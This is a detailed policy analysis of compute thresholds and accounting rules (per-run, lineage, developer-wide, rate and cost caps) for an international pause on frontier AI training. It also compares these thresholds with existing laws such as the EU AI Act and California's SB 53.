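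The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why its team chose the levels it did. The team starts from the premise that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but those predictions assume that methods and data stay fixed, and it is hard to infer a model's practical abilities from them. The team argues that this uncertainty calls for a low limit, and admits that it would still be gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence.

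The second reason is the delay before a treaty takes effect, which the team expected to be one to two years from the time of writing. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the treaty would achieve what took between 3×10^24 and 9×10^24 FLOP when the team wrote. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24 FLOP, both fall within that range. By the time the ban applied, it might therefore permit new models about as good as these two, although it looks like a large step back from the frontier.

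The team wants the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, to be high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and says that models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. By monitoring the runs above it, the technical body would also see whether methods were improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research. If they were, the body could lower the thresholds.

The team acknowledges that a ban with a higher compute threshold would be easier to monitor, but gave this little weight. The draft instead requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The team says 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

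That figure is correct only under favourable assumptions, which the treaty's notes state but the team's later explanation omits. The notes assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which gives the same rate as 16-bit arithmetic at 100%. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.3×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and need about five years, or two and a half in 8-bit arithmetic.

This correction favours the treaty, because a small, unmonitored cluster would probably take longer to reach the banned amount of compute than the drafters claim, provided that its owner doesn't secretly link it to others. The monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP offers much less protection. The same cluster would reach it in a week on the drafters' assumptions and in 18 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The drafters accept that people could do this on undeclared chips.

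### Why the proposals differ by a factor of a thousand

Other plans would ban only much larger training runs. The last column of the table shows how long the example developer would take to reach each limit in a single run.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Lower tier | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None specified | 3 days |
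| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | 293 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 | 293 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 FLOP in the second row as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as a figure that regulatory proposals often use and that triggers closer scrutiny. Their plan is mainly about how to enforce a limit, whatever its level. The figures for Miotti and colleagues also come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

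Most of the remaining disagreement is about what the cap is for. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre wants a hard limit that stops runaway development towards superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent systems that could seriously disrupt society, and relies on legal liability and licensing to deal with such systems. Scher and colleagues want to keep new models below the existing frontier, because they don't know how far above it the danger begins.

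A cap of 10^27 FLOP is a poor definition of a pause in the ordinary sense. The example developer's finished model took 3×10^26 FLOP, so the company could use more than three times as much compute on its next run and still comply. Aguirre describes his first step as a pause, but the US government would only tell companies to stop new runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. This would affect only companies that were about to exceed the cap.

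His limit also applies to all the compute behind a model's output, including data preparation, earlier training and the training of any teacher models, so it isn't strictly a per-run cap. It is considerably stricter than the Commission's method would be at the same number, although both proposals at 10^27 look identical in the table.

### The example developer under three caps

The next table treats each activity as a single run, or each experiment in the case of (c), and counts only the new training.

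| Planned activity | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New pretraining run, 5×10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| (b) Continued pretraining, 5×10^25 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| (c) Forty experiments, 5×10^23 each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| (d) Reinforcement learning, 3×10^25 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The lowest cap leaves the company with 3% of its planned compute, all of it for experiments. Under the draft treaty, each experiment would need approval, because it uses 5×10^23 FLOP, which is above the monitored threshold. A cap of 10^26 FLOP blocks the new pretraining run, which accounts for five sixths of the planned compute, but lets the company keep improving an existing model whose training used three times as much compute as the cap allows. If that earlier compute counted toward the cap, continued pretraining and reinforcement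 learning on the model would both be forbidden. The highest cap allows everything the company planned.

The draft treaty may not even permit the experiments. Scher and colleagues include large "hyperparameter searches" in their definition of a training run. In these, a developer trains many models with different settings, such as how strongly each error changes the parameters, to find which works best. If the forty experiments form one search, an inspector could count them as a single run of 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the ban's threshold. If each tests a separate idea, they are forty legal runs. The inspector could not tell which is the case from the chips' activity and would have to look at the research plan. The opposite problem arises if the company divides its pretraining into several runs that each stay below the cap.

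### What the verifier has to measure

To use the first formula, a verifier needs the number of parameters active per token and the number of tokens processed, which requires access to code, data and checkpoints. The second formula requires the number of chips, the hours they ran, their utilisation and the number format. For both, the verifier must also know where the run began and ended, and what else the counting rules include.

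The verifier can sometimes skip most of this, because a ceiling on a customer's total compute is also a ceiling on any single workload, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) points out. The example developer's ceiling for six months is 1.6×10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so the verifier can rule out a run above 10^27 FLOP if it is confident that average utilisation stayed below 64%. In 8-bit arithmetic that threshold drops to 32%, and the company's usual 40% would be enough to break the cap, so the number format matters more here than the exact utilisation.

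The same shortcut doesn't work at the lowest cap, because 1% of the cluster could exceed that cap in 29 days while the other 99,000 chips served customers. The verifier would have to find out what small groups of chips in the building were doing.

The closer a run is to the limit, the more accurate the verifier's estimate must be. Each of the three caps is twice the compute of an activity in the company's plan: 10^24 is twice one experiment, 10^26 is twice the continued pretraining, and 10^27 is twice the new pretraining run. A 30% error would not change whether any of these activities falls under its cap. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic produces a twofold error, enough to put all three estimates right at their caps. Leaving out the compute for synthetic data or a teacher model can cause an even larger error.

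Once a cap exists, however, developers have a reason to plan runs just below it, which makes the Commission's 30% margin a problem. A company that reports 8×10^25 FLOP may have used up to 1.04×10^26 and still meet the Commission's accuracy standard. This uncertainty is acceptable if crossing a threshold leads to extra duties, but a ban needs a clear answer on whether a run exceeded the cap. One solution is to make companies stop at a reported 7.7×10^25 FLOP, so that the true figure stays within 10^26 even if it is 30% higher than reported. Companies would lose almost a quarter of the compute that the cap allows, unless they could offer the verifier a more precise measurement.

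An honest estimate made before training can also turn out wrong, because a developer whose model is still improving at the planned number of tokens has good reason to keep training. To address this, the draft treaty requires a FLOP estimate in advance and, during the run, allows only small changes that the technical body has already approved. A verifier that checks only the original plan would miss the extra training, so it has to keep a running total of the compute used until training stops.

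## Limits on compute added up over runs, developers or time

A running total is only useful if the developer and the verifier agree on when it resets to zero. Under a per-run cap, it resets whenever a new run starts. The example developer's new pretraining run needs 5×10^26 FLOP, five times a cap of 10^26. The company could split it into six runs of 8.3×10^25 FLOP, each lasting 24 days and starting from the previous run's checkpoint. Every run would comply, and the company would end up with much the same model.

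Defining where one run ends is hard. Chips fail and engineers routinely restart large runs from checkpoints, so an interruption can't mark the end. Developers often alter the data mix partway through pretraining, so a change of data can't mark it either. But if every resumption counts as part of the original run, a single run could last for years and span several companies.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the same manoeuvre under laws that impose extra duties above a compute threshold. In the paper's example, a developer has a model that falls below the threshold. Instead of training a stronger one from scratch, it fine-tunes the old model on general-purpose data. Each stage uses less compute than the threshold, but their total exceeds it. A developer can do the same with "model expansion", by adding untrained parameters to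 a finished model and training the enlarged version.

The remedy is to add up compute over something the developer can't restart at will, such as the training of a model and all the earlier models it was built from, or all the training a company does in six months. A limit on computing speed instead restricts how quickly any total can grow.

### A budget for each model lineage

A lineage cap limits the total compute used to train a model, across all the runs that produced it. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP, the company with six linked runs exceeds it during the second run.

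*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most exact definition of what belongs to a lineage, which it calls the "compute causal graph". For any output of a model, the graph contains every earlier computation where a different result could have changed that output. The graph stops where a person has significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

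A cap on compute added up over runs needs a ledger with an entry for every checkpoint, giving its parent checkpoint, the FLOP added since that parent, and the source of the data. Only the developer sees all of this, so it has to keep the ledger and pass it on with the parameters if it sells or publishes the model. The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) already requires a report on each monitored run, and adding the parent checkpoint would turn these reports into a lineage ledger. The treaty's technical staff could check the data in person at a secure site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

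Counting every small adjustment would create a lot of paperwork. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of pretraining, and that at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or in several instalments. They derive this figure from a study of how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% improvement, which takes this much extra compute:

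0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more

For the example developer's finished model, 15% is 4.5×10^25 FLOP. Continued pretraining exceeds that and reinforcement learning doesn't, but both count because together they come to 27%. The 15% rule is weak because it is based on how well a model predicts text, which is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute, so a pause that ignored everything below 15% could miss important gains.

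A lineage cap also has to specify whether compute from before the pause counts. If it counts, the finished model is already over 10^26 FLOP. The cap doesn't limit the number of lineages, so in six months the example developer could train six unrelated models with 10^26 FLOP each.

### A budget for each developer

A developer-wide cap limits the total compute a company uses for training in a fixed period, across all its models. A per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP allows the example developer's continued pretraining (5×10^25), forty experiments (2×10^25 in total) and reinforcement learning (3×10^25). These add up to exactly 10^26 FLOP, so a developer-wide cap of the same size over six months would also allow them, but no further training in that period.

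A small error could then put the company over the cap. If the chips had run at 41% utilisation instead of 40% for the same number of hours, the company would have used 1.025×10^26 FLOP. To allow for the Commission's 30% margin of error, it could plan to use only 7.7×10^25 FLOP. That would cover continued pretraining plus the experiments, but not continued pretraining plus reinforcement learning.

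None of the numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from eight proposals caps compute added up over runs, developers or time, although five of the proposals include reporting of compute use. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention "compute usage quotas" as one rule that governments could set, and their comparison with taxation suggests how to enforce one. Chips could stop after a set number of FLOP, much as income tax is withheld from wages, and reviews of compute logs would serve as an audit.

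The ledger must record the total computation on all the chips a developer uses, and how much of it went to training and how much to inference. Someone other than the developer can record the total. Aguirre would make whoever has custody of the hardware report it to a national agency, and later to an international one as well. Eventually the hardware would also report directly to the international agency. A regulator would still have to combine reports from the company's own buildings and from every cloud provider it rents from, because the registered owner of a chip may not be the one training on it. It would also need a rule for subsidiaries and joint ventures, or a company could get around the limit by splitting itself into several developers instead of splitting its runs.

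If the limit applies to fixed six-month periods, the example developer could also use its 10^26 FLOP in the last month of one period and another 10^26 in the first month of the next. A rolling limit, which applies to any six months in a row, prevents this. But the developer could still add 10^26 FLOP to the same model every six months for as long as the pause lasts, so a long pause would need a lineage cap as well.

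### A limit on the speed of computing

A cap in FLOP/s limits how fast a developer can compute, and therefore also the total over any period. For example, a developer capped at 10^19 FLOP/s could perform at most 1.6×10^26 FLOP in six months.

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a cap. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence starting at 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit anything above 10^19. Aguirre's proposal would start regulation at 10^18 FLOP/s and set the cap at 10^20. The example developer's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of about 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s, which is nearly ten times the first cap and about 1% below the second.

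If the lower figure applies to the company's whole capacity, about 10,100 chips could stay on, and the cap would delay the training and experiments without forbidding any of them. At 40% utilisation, continued pretraining, the experiments and reinforcement learning would together take 289 days instead of 29, and the new pretraining run would take four years.

But the two caps may not measure the same thing. Koopmanschap and Barten list both as limits on processing speed, without specifying whether they apply to a building, a company or a single AI system. Aguirre's cap limits the compute a model uses to produce its next output, divided by the time that takes. He wants to keep AI systems from operating too fast as well as from becoming too powerful. A company could train at 10^21 FLOP/s without breaking this cap, as long as it stayed within his separate limit of 10^27 FLOP in total.

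Aguirre approximates the rate for a steadily running model by the speed of the cluster it runs on. The example developer could therefore serve one model from its entire cluster, though it would be close to the cap if the rule counts peak speed. With 8-bit arithmetic, the peak doubles to 2×10^20, which is above the cap, but the speed achieved at 40% utilisation is about 8×10^19, which is below it. So a rate cap, too, needs a rule on number formats and on whether peak or achieved speed counts.

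Limits on training compute do not count the compute used to run the model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s does apply to compute used to run models, but it is loose, since a model with 1 trillion active parameters could write about 50 million tokens per second under it.

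If a rate cap applies to capacity, the only record it needs is an inventory of chips, which each site's owner keeps and inspectors can check by counting the chips. In Aguirre's version, the hardware in any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.

If a rate cap applies to each site, developers can also get around it by splitting work between sites, since ten sites can each run at 10^19 FLOP/s. The measures in *A Narrow Path* are meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and in that time even a constant 10^19 FLOP/s adds up to 6.3×10^27 FLOP. That is about six times the plan's limit on total training compute, so the rate cap can't replace the limit on the total.

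The table below treats both rates as limits on the company's total capacity, and leaves out compute from before the pause.

| Limit | (a) New pretraining run | (b), (c) and (d) together |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP per run | Forbidden as one run, allowed as six | Allowed |
| 10^26 FLOP per lineage | Forbidden | Allowed; (b) and (d) use 8×10^25 of one budget |
| 10^26 FLOP per developer in six months | Forbidden | Allowed, with nothing left over |
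| 10^19 FLOP/s | Allowed, but takes four years | Allowed, but takes 289 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Allowed, in 146 days | Allowed, in 29 days |

### Merged models, distilled models and experiments

Ledgers are harder to keep when engineers combine models, because the result has more than one parent. Suppose the example developer makes three copies of its finished model, trains each on a different subject with 5×10^25 FLOP, and averages their parameters. Averaging takes almost no computation and isn't training, so a per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow every step. A lineage cap that adds up the compute of all the parents would count 1.5×10^26 FLOP of new training and forbid the merged model.

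If the earlier compute also counts, the ledger must include it only once. Aguirre's graph is a set of computations, so the 3×10^26 FLOP that the copies share appears in it once. The merged model's total is then 4.5×10^26 FLOP, which is below his cap of 10^27. Counting the shared compute three times would raise the total to 1.05×10^27 FLOP and put the model over the cap.

Counting a merged model's training compute as the sum of its parents' compute probably overstates what the model can do, because averaging separately trained models is a crude substitute for training one model on all their data. But counting only the largest parent's compute would let a developer train any number of models in parallel and merge them without the rest of the compute counting toward the limit. The sum is therefore the safer rule for a pause. A cap on each developer's total compute makes the choice unnecessary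 if one company trained all the parents, but two companies could each reach their own cap and then merge their models.

A lineage cap can count all of a teacher model's training compute toward the total for a student distilled from it, as Aguirre does. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly suggest that laws cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. They also suggest lowering the threshold for students by a factor of about ten, to match the compute that distillation saves.

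The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5. They also cite a model that took a fiftieth of the compute, but they acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure savings. Counting the teacher's compute is stricter, but it doesn't depend on a guess about how much distillation saves.

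A developer-wide budget counts the teacher model's training once, in the period when it took place. If that was before the pause, or at another company, it doesn't count. The compute used to generate new outputs from the teacher may not count either, since generating text is inference. The private synthetic data in the earlier example took 5.6×10^25 FLOP to generate, which is over half the budget. A developer-wide rule therefore has to specify that generating training data counts as training.

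Experiments raise the opposite problem, because they can shape a model without contributing any of its parameters. Suppose the forty experiments test different settings for the new model. If an engineer uses the results to choose the best settings, Aguirre's exemption for discarded trials excludes the experiments' 2×10^25 FLOP from the model's total. If a program chooses the settings, that compute appears to count, because no person intervenes between the experiments and the final model. A developer could then exclude it from the model's total by having someone approve the program's choice, but a developer-wide budget counts it however the settings are chosen.

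### What each ledger demands of the verifier

To check a developer-wide cap, a verifier needs fleet totals and a reliable split between training and inference, but doesn't need to know which model each chip was working on. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would keep the example developer's cluster busy for 29 days, or 16% of the half-year. If the cluster served customers for the rest of the time, a classifier that mistook 3% of inference for training, roughly the error rate Rahman and Tajdari found, would add 1.6×10^25 FLOP to the developer's apparent training total. A developer that had used exactly its budget of 10^26 FLOP would therefore appear to have exceeded it by 16%. The verifier could subtract the expected error, but only if the classifier performed as well in a real data centre as in tests.

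A classifier may also err in the other direction, by labeling part of the 3×10^25 FLOP used for reinforcement learning as inference. The verifier would have to either examine the declared reinforcement learning separately or count all computing, in which case the cap would also limit service to customers.

A lineage cap requires far more access. The verifier has to confirm that a model declared as new began with random parameters, that its developer has listed every parent and teacher, and that the reported FLOP between checkpoints are correct. Omitting one ancestor can lower the total by 3×10^26 FLOP, and a fleet meter would not detect the omission if that ancestor was trained before the pause. There may be no complete history of published models that other people have modified and merged. A regulator with legal access to a company's files could enforce a lineage cap, but a developer-wide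 cap is more realistic between rival states.

### The objection that developer-wide caps stop harmless work

A developer-wide cap counts compute for a weather model or a medical image classifier the same way as compute for a frontier language model. A company with many products could therefore reach its limit without training anything dangerous, while a specialist laboratory with the same limit could use all of it on one powerful model. The cap would also restrict safety research that involves training models.

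Supporters can answer that a budget lets the company choose which work to cut. The example developer could cancel its continued pretraining and have 5×10^25 FLOP for other work. But a company under commercial pressure may well cut the harmless work first.

Exemptions like those in the draft treaty are a better answer, because inspectors would examine code and data only for work that a company claims is exempt.

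Exempting all small runs would again let developers evade the limit by splitting runs, though it would be simpler. If runs below 10^24 FLOP didn't count, the forty experiments would be exempt, and so would a large pretraining run divided into several hundred pieces. The exemption would have to apply to small lineages instead, which means keeping at least a basic record of each model's parents. Having no exemption and making harmless projects wait may be easier during a six-month pause, but it would be much harder to justify over 20 years.

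## Compute and cost thresholds in existing laws

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law, mostly at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. None of these laws forbids a training run, but a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to report on it, test it or publish a safety plan. A threshold that works for a reporting duty can work badly as a ban, though negotiators of a pause may still want to use these figures because companies already plan around them.

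### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

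The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and capacity. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were joined by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. The example developer's cluster is 1% below that figure in 16-bit arithmetic and almost twice it in 8-bit. Moving half the chips to a second data centre would put each site at about half the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and just below it in 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists it as defunct.

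The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the Act provides for revising the threshold. The Commission can do this without a new law.

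California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Under an earlier version analysed by a State Assembly committee, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027 onwards, while the $100 million threshold stayed in the statute.

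Newsom did sign a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it, and has no cost test, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

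The original version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) had both a compute and a cost threshold, and prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the cost threshold and the ban on risky releases, and adopts California's compute and revenue tests. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

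Illinois uses the same two tests in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Some duties begin in 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

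| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the government, including on planned training | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in total | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan and means of shutdown before training | Vetoed 2024 |
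| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 since the 2026 amendment | As SB 53, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports and an annual independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

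The example developer could carry out its whole plan under every law in the table. Its finished model took 3×10^26 FLOP, which is already above all the general thresholds, so the company would mostly have to file more reports. Its forty experiments, at 5×10^23 FLOP each, are far below those thresholds. But if one of them had used mainly biological sequences, the executive order would have required a report on it.

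### When a reporting threshold becomes a ban

Scholefield and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may need attention. Some errors are acceptable in a filter. If a developer estimates that a run used 1.1×10^26 FLOP when it actually used 9×10^25, it publishes a report that SB 53 didn't require. If it instead underestimates a run and wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold, California misses a report on a model that is barely above it.

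Under a ban at the same figure, overestimating the compute means cancelling a legal run that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to prepare, while underestimating it means that a forbidden model gets trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose to limit FLOP rather than capabilities because governments can enforce a compute limit before the run. That advantage is lost if the verifier counts the FLOP only after the run has finished.

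The penalties in existing laws are also better suited to punishing missing paperwork than to preventing forbidden training. Under New York's amended act, a large developer that hasn't filed its disclosure statement pays $1,000 a day, which comes to $146,000 over the 146 days of the example developer's pretraining run. Other violations carry fines of at most $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, and also let a court order the company to stop violating the law. Even the original fines look small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that a run costs. A ban would need the court order, or some other power to halt the run.

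A ban on training above a compute threshold would give every developer good reason to train as close to the limit as it could. California's threshold of 10^26 operations gives developers little reason to weaken a flagship model, because staying below it only spares them some reporting. Existing laws produce little information about runs just below their thresholds, because developers below them have few duties or none. California's SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. A pause that used the 10^26 figure would therefore need a second, lower threshold for reporting, as in the draft treaty, where monitoring starts at a hundredth of the banned amount.

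SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that they keep applying to frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A legislature that wants to regulate only the leading companies would respond by raising the threshold, whereas a ban would have to lower it as methods improve.

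This difference in purpose helps explain why proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than the laws do. Of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Tolga Bilge's treaty is one of the few with an outright ban. Under it, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could train them above 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the American reporting threshold.

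A very low threshold can be reasonable for a reporting requirement but unworkable for a ban. The executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological-sequence models, which a hundred H100s at 40% utilisation reach in 29 days. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a cluster that small. Reports from honest laboratories would still have been useful to the government even if others didn't report, but a ban at that level would mostly restrain the laboratories that chose to obey it.

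### Notice afterwards and proof beforehand

Most of the duties in these laws apply only after a model has been trained, which is too late for a pause. California's transparency report is due when a company releases a model, which may be months after training ended. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these cover models that already exist. The executive order was better because it covered planned training, but companies only had to tell the government about their plans and didn't need permission.

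New York's amended act comes closest to setting a condition on training. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. It doesn't have to include the planned FLOP, the data or the training method, so an official couldn't tell from it whether the next run would break a compute limit.

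Illinois's audits get closer to proof. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state's Senate approved, the auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted documents. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These are sensible rules for any verifier. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties on safety frameworks and transparency, and isn't required to recount the FLOP. The audits are also annual, so the example developer could start and finish its new pretraining run between two of them with seven months to spare.

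A company that wants to stay outside these laws makes the first estimate of whether it crosses their thresholds, and no official has to confirm it. The drafters of SB 53 were aware of the problem. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will apply to it, how complex that determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. These are aims for future revisions of a reporting law, but a pause would need to meet them before it takes effect, because it has to settle whether a training run is legal before the run starts.

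### Putting a price on compute

Legislators have also tried to define frontier models by what they cost. The original RAISE Act spells out how to calculate the cost, and the earlier version of SB 1047 used a similar method:

compute cost = chip-hours in the final training run × average published price per chip-hour

The price is the average that US cloud providers were advertising when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", regardless of what the developer actually paid. The same training run therefore has the same assessed cost whether the developer owns its chips, rents them, or gets cheap computing from a cloud provider that has invested in it. Otherwise, a supplier could bring a run under the threshold by charging less.

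However, the act doesn't specify which cloud prices to use. Providers charge different hourly rates for on-demand use and a year's reservation, and a developer could reasonably choose either. The act also doesn't say how to average prices across providers or types of chip. Finally, it counts only the final run. A company that spends 10% of its research computing budget on final runs, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, could spend almost $1 billion on research computing and still be below a $100 million threshold.

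At 40% utilisation, the example developer's new pretraining run needs 351 million H100-hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. By that estimate, the developer's run costs about $500 million, or $1.42 per H100-hour. The hourly rate would be $3.56 if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, as the notes to the institute's draft treaty assume, because each chip would do more computation per hour.

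The table shows how the result changes with the rental rate, again at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. The rates other than $1.42 are illustrative. The last two columns give the training compute at which a law combining thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million would cover a model.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of the new pretraining run | Covered above, if both thresholds apply | Covered above, if either is enough |
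|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $1.4 billion | 10^26 FLOP | 3.6×10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $702 million | 10^26 FLOP | 7.1×10^25 FLOP |
| $1.42 | $500 million | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $351 million | 1.4×10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $176 million | 2.8×10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The new pretraining run costs more than $100 million at every rate in the table, and would fall below that only if an H100-hour cost less than 28 cents. Whether continued pretraining exceeds $100 million depends on the rate, since its 35 million chip-hours cost $50 million at $1.42 per hour and $140 million at $4.

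The effect of computing prices depends on whether a law joins its compute and cost thresholds with "and" or "or". SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used "and", so models well above 10^26 FLOP would be exempt if computing were cheap enough. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses "or", so it covers smaller models when computing is expensive, and its cost threshold has no effect once the price falls below $1.42. For a pause, "or" is safer because a fall in prices can't weaken the compute limit.

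### Why falling prices move the line

A limit in dollars permits more training as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP fell by 30% a year, $100 million would buy 2.9 times as much training after three years. The price of a FLOP can fall even if the rent for a chip goes up. For example, a new chip that costs twice as much per hour but does four times as much arithmetic halves the price of each FLOP. A verifier therefore has to know which chips a developer used as well as the average rental price.

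Skilled engineering has the same effect. If the example developer raised its utilisation from 40% to 50%, its new pretraining run would cost 20% less for the same number of FLOP. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could halve the cost. The best engineers could therefore train the largest models under a cost limit, although they may be the people a pause is most meant to restrain.

The pause itself might also lower chip rental prices. Developers that stopped training would no longer need some of their chips, and would probably rent them out or give up their reservations. If rental prices fell by half, a pause defined by cost would permit twice as much training as its negotiators intended. The negotiators could prevent this by fixing the price used to calculate cost for the whole pause, but the limit would then effectively be on chip-hours.

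The original RAISE Act fixes the price of computing at the start of each training run. This only prevents a model that has crossed the cost threshold from dropping back below it when prices fall during training. Developers still have a reason to wait for cheaper computing before they start a run, and it is unclear which price applies if they resume from a checkpoint a year later.

### The accounts a verifier would need

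To check the cost of a run, a verifier needs to know how many hours each type of chip worked on it, when it started and what cloud providers charged at the time. If the chips were rented, the verifier can compare the developer's records with the cloud provider's usage records and invoices. A developer that owns its chips may have no outside party to confirm its figures, but its scheduling software would show which chips took part in the run, and electricity meters could confirm that they were busy. Someone would also have to archive advertised prices, preferably a public body that calculates the average for everybody.

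The developer's ordinary financial accounts are a poor substitute for these records. Suppose it bought its 100,000 chips for $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use, and spreads the $3 billion cost over four years. The new pretraining run takes up a tenth of that period, so the accounts would show about $300 million for chips, plus electricity, buildings and staff. If the company spread the cost over six years instead, the chip figure for the same run would be $200 million.

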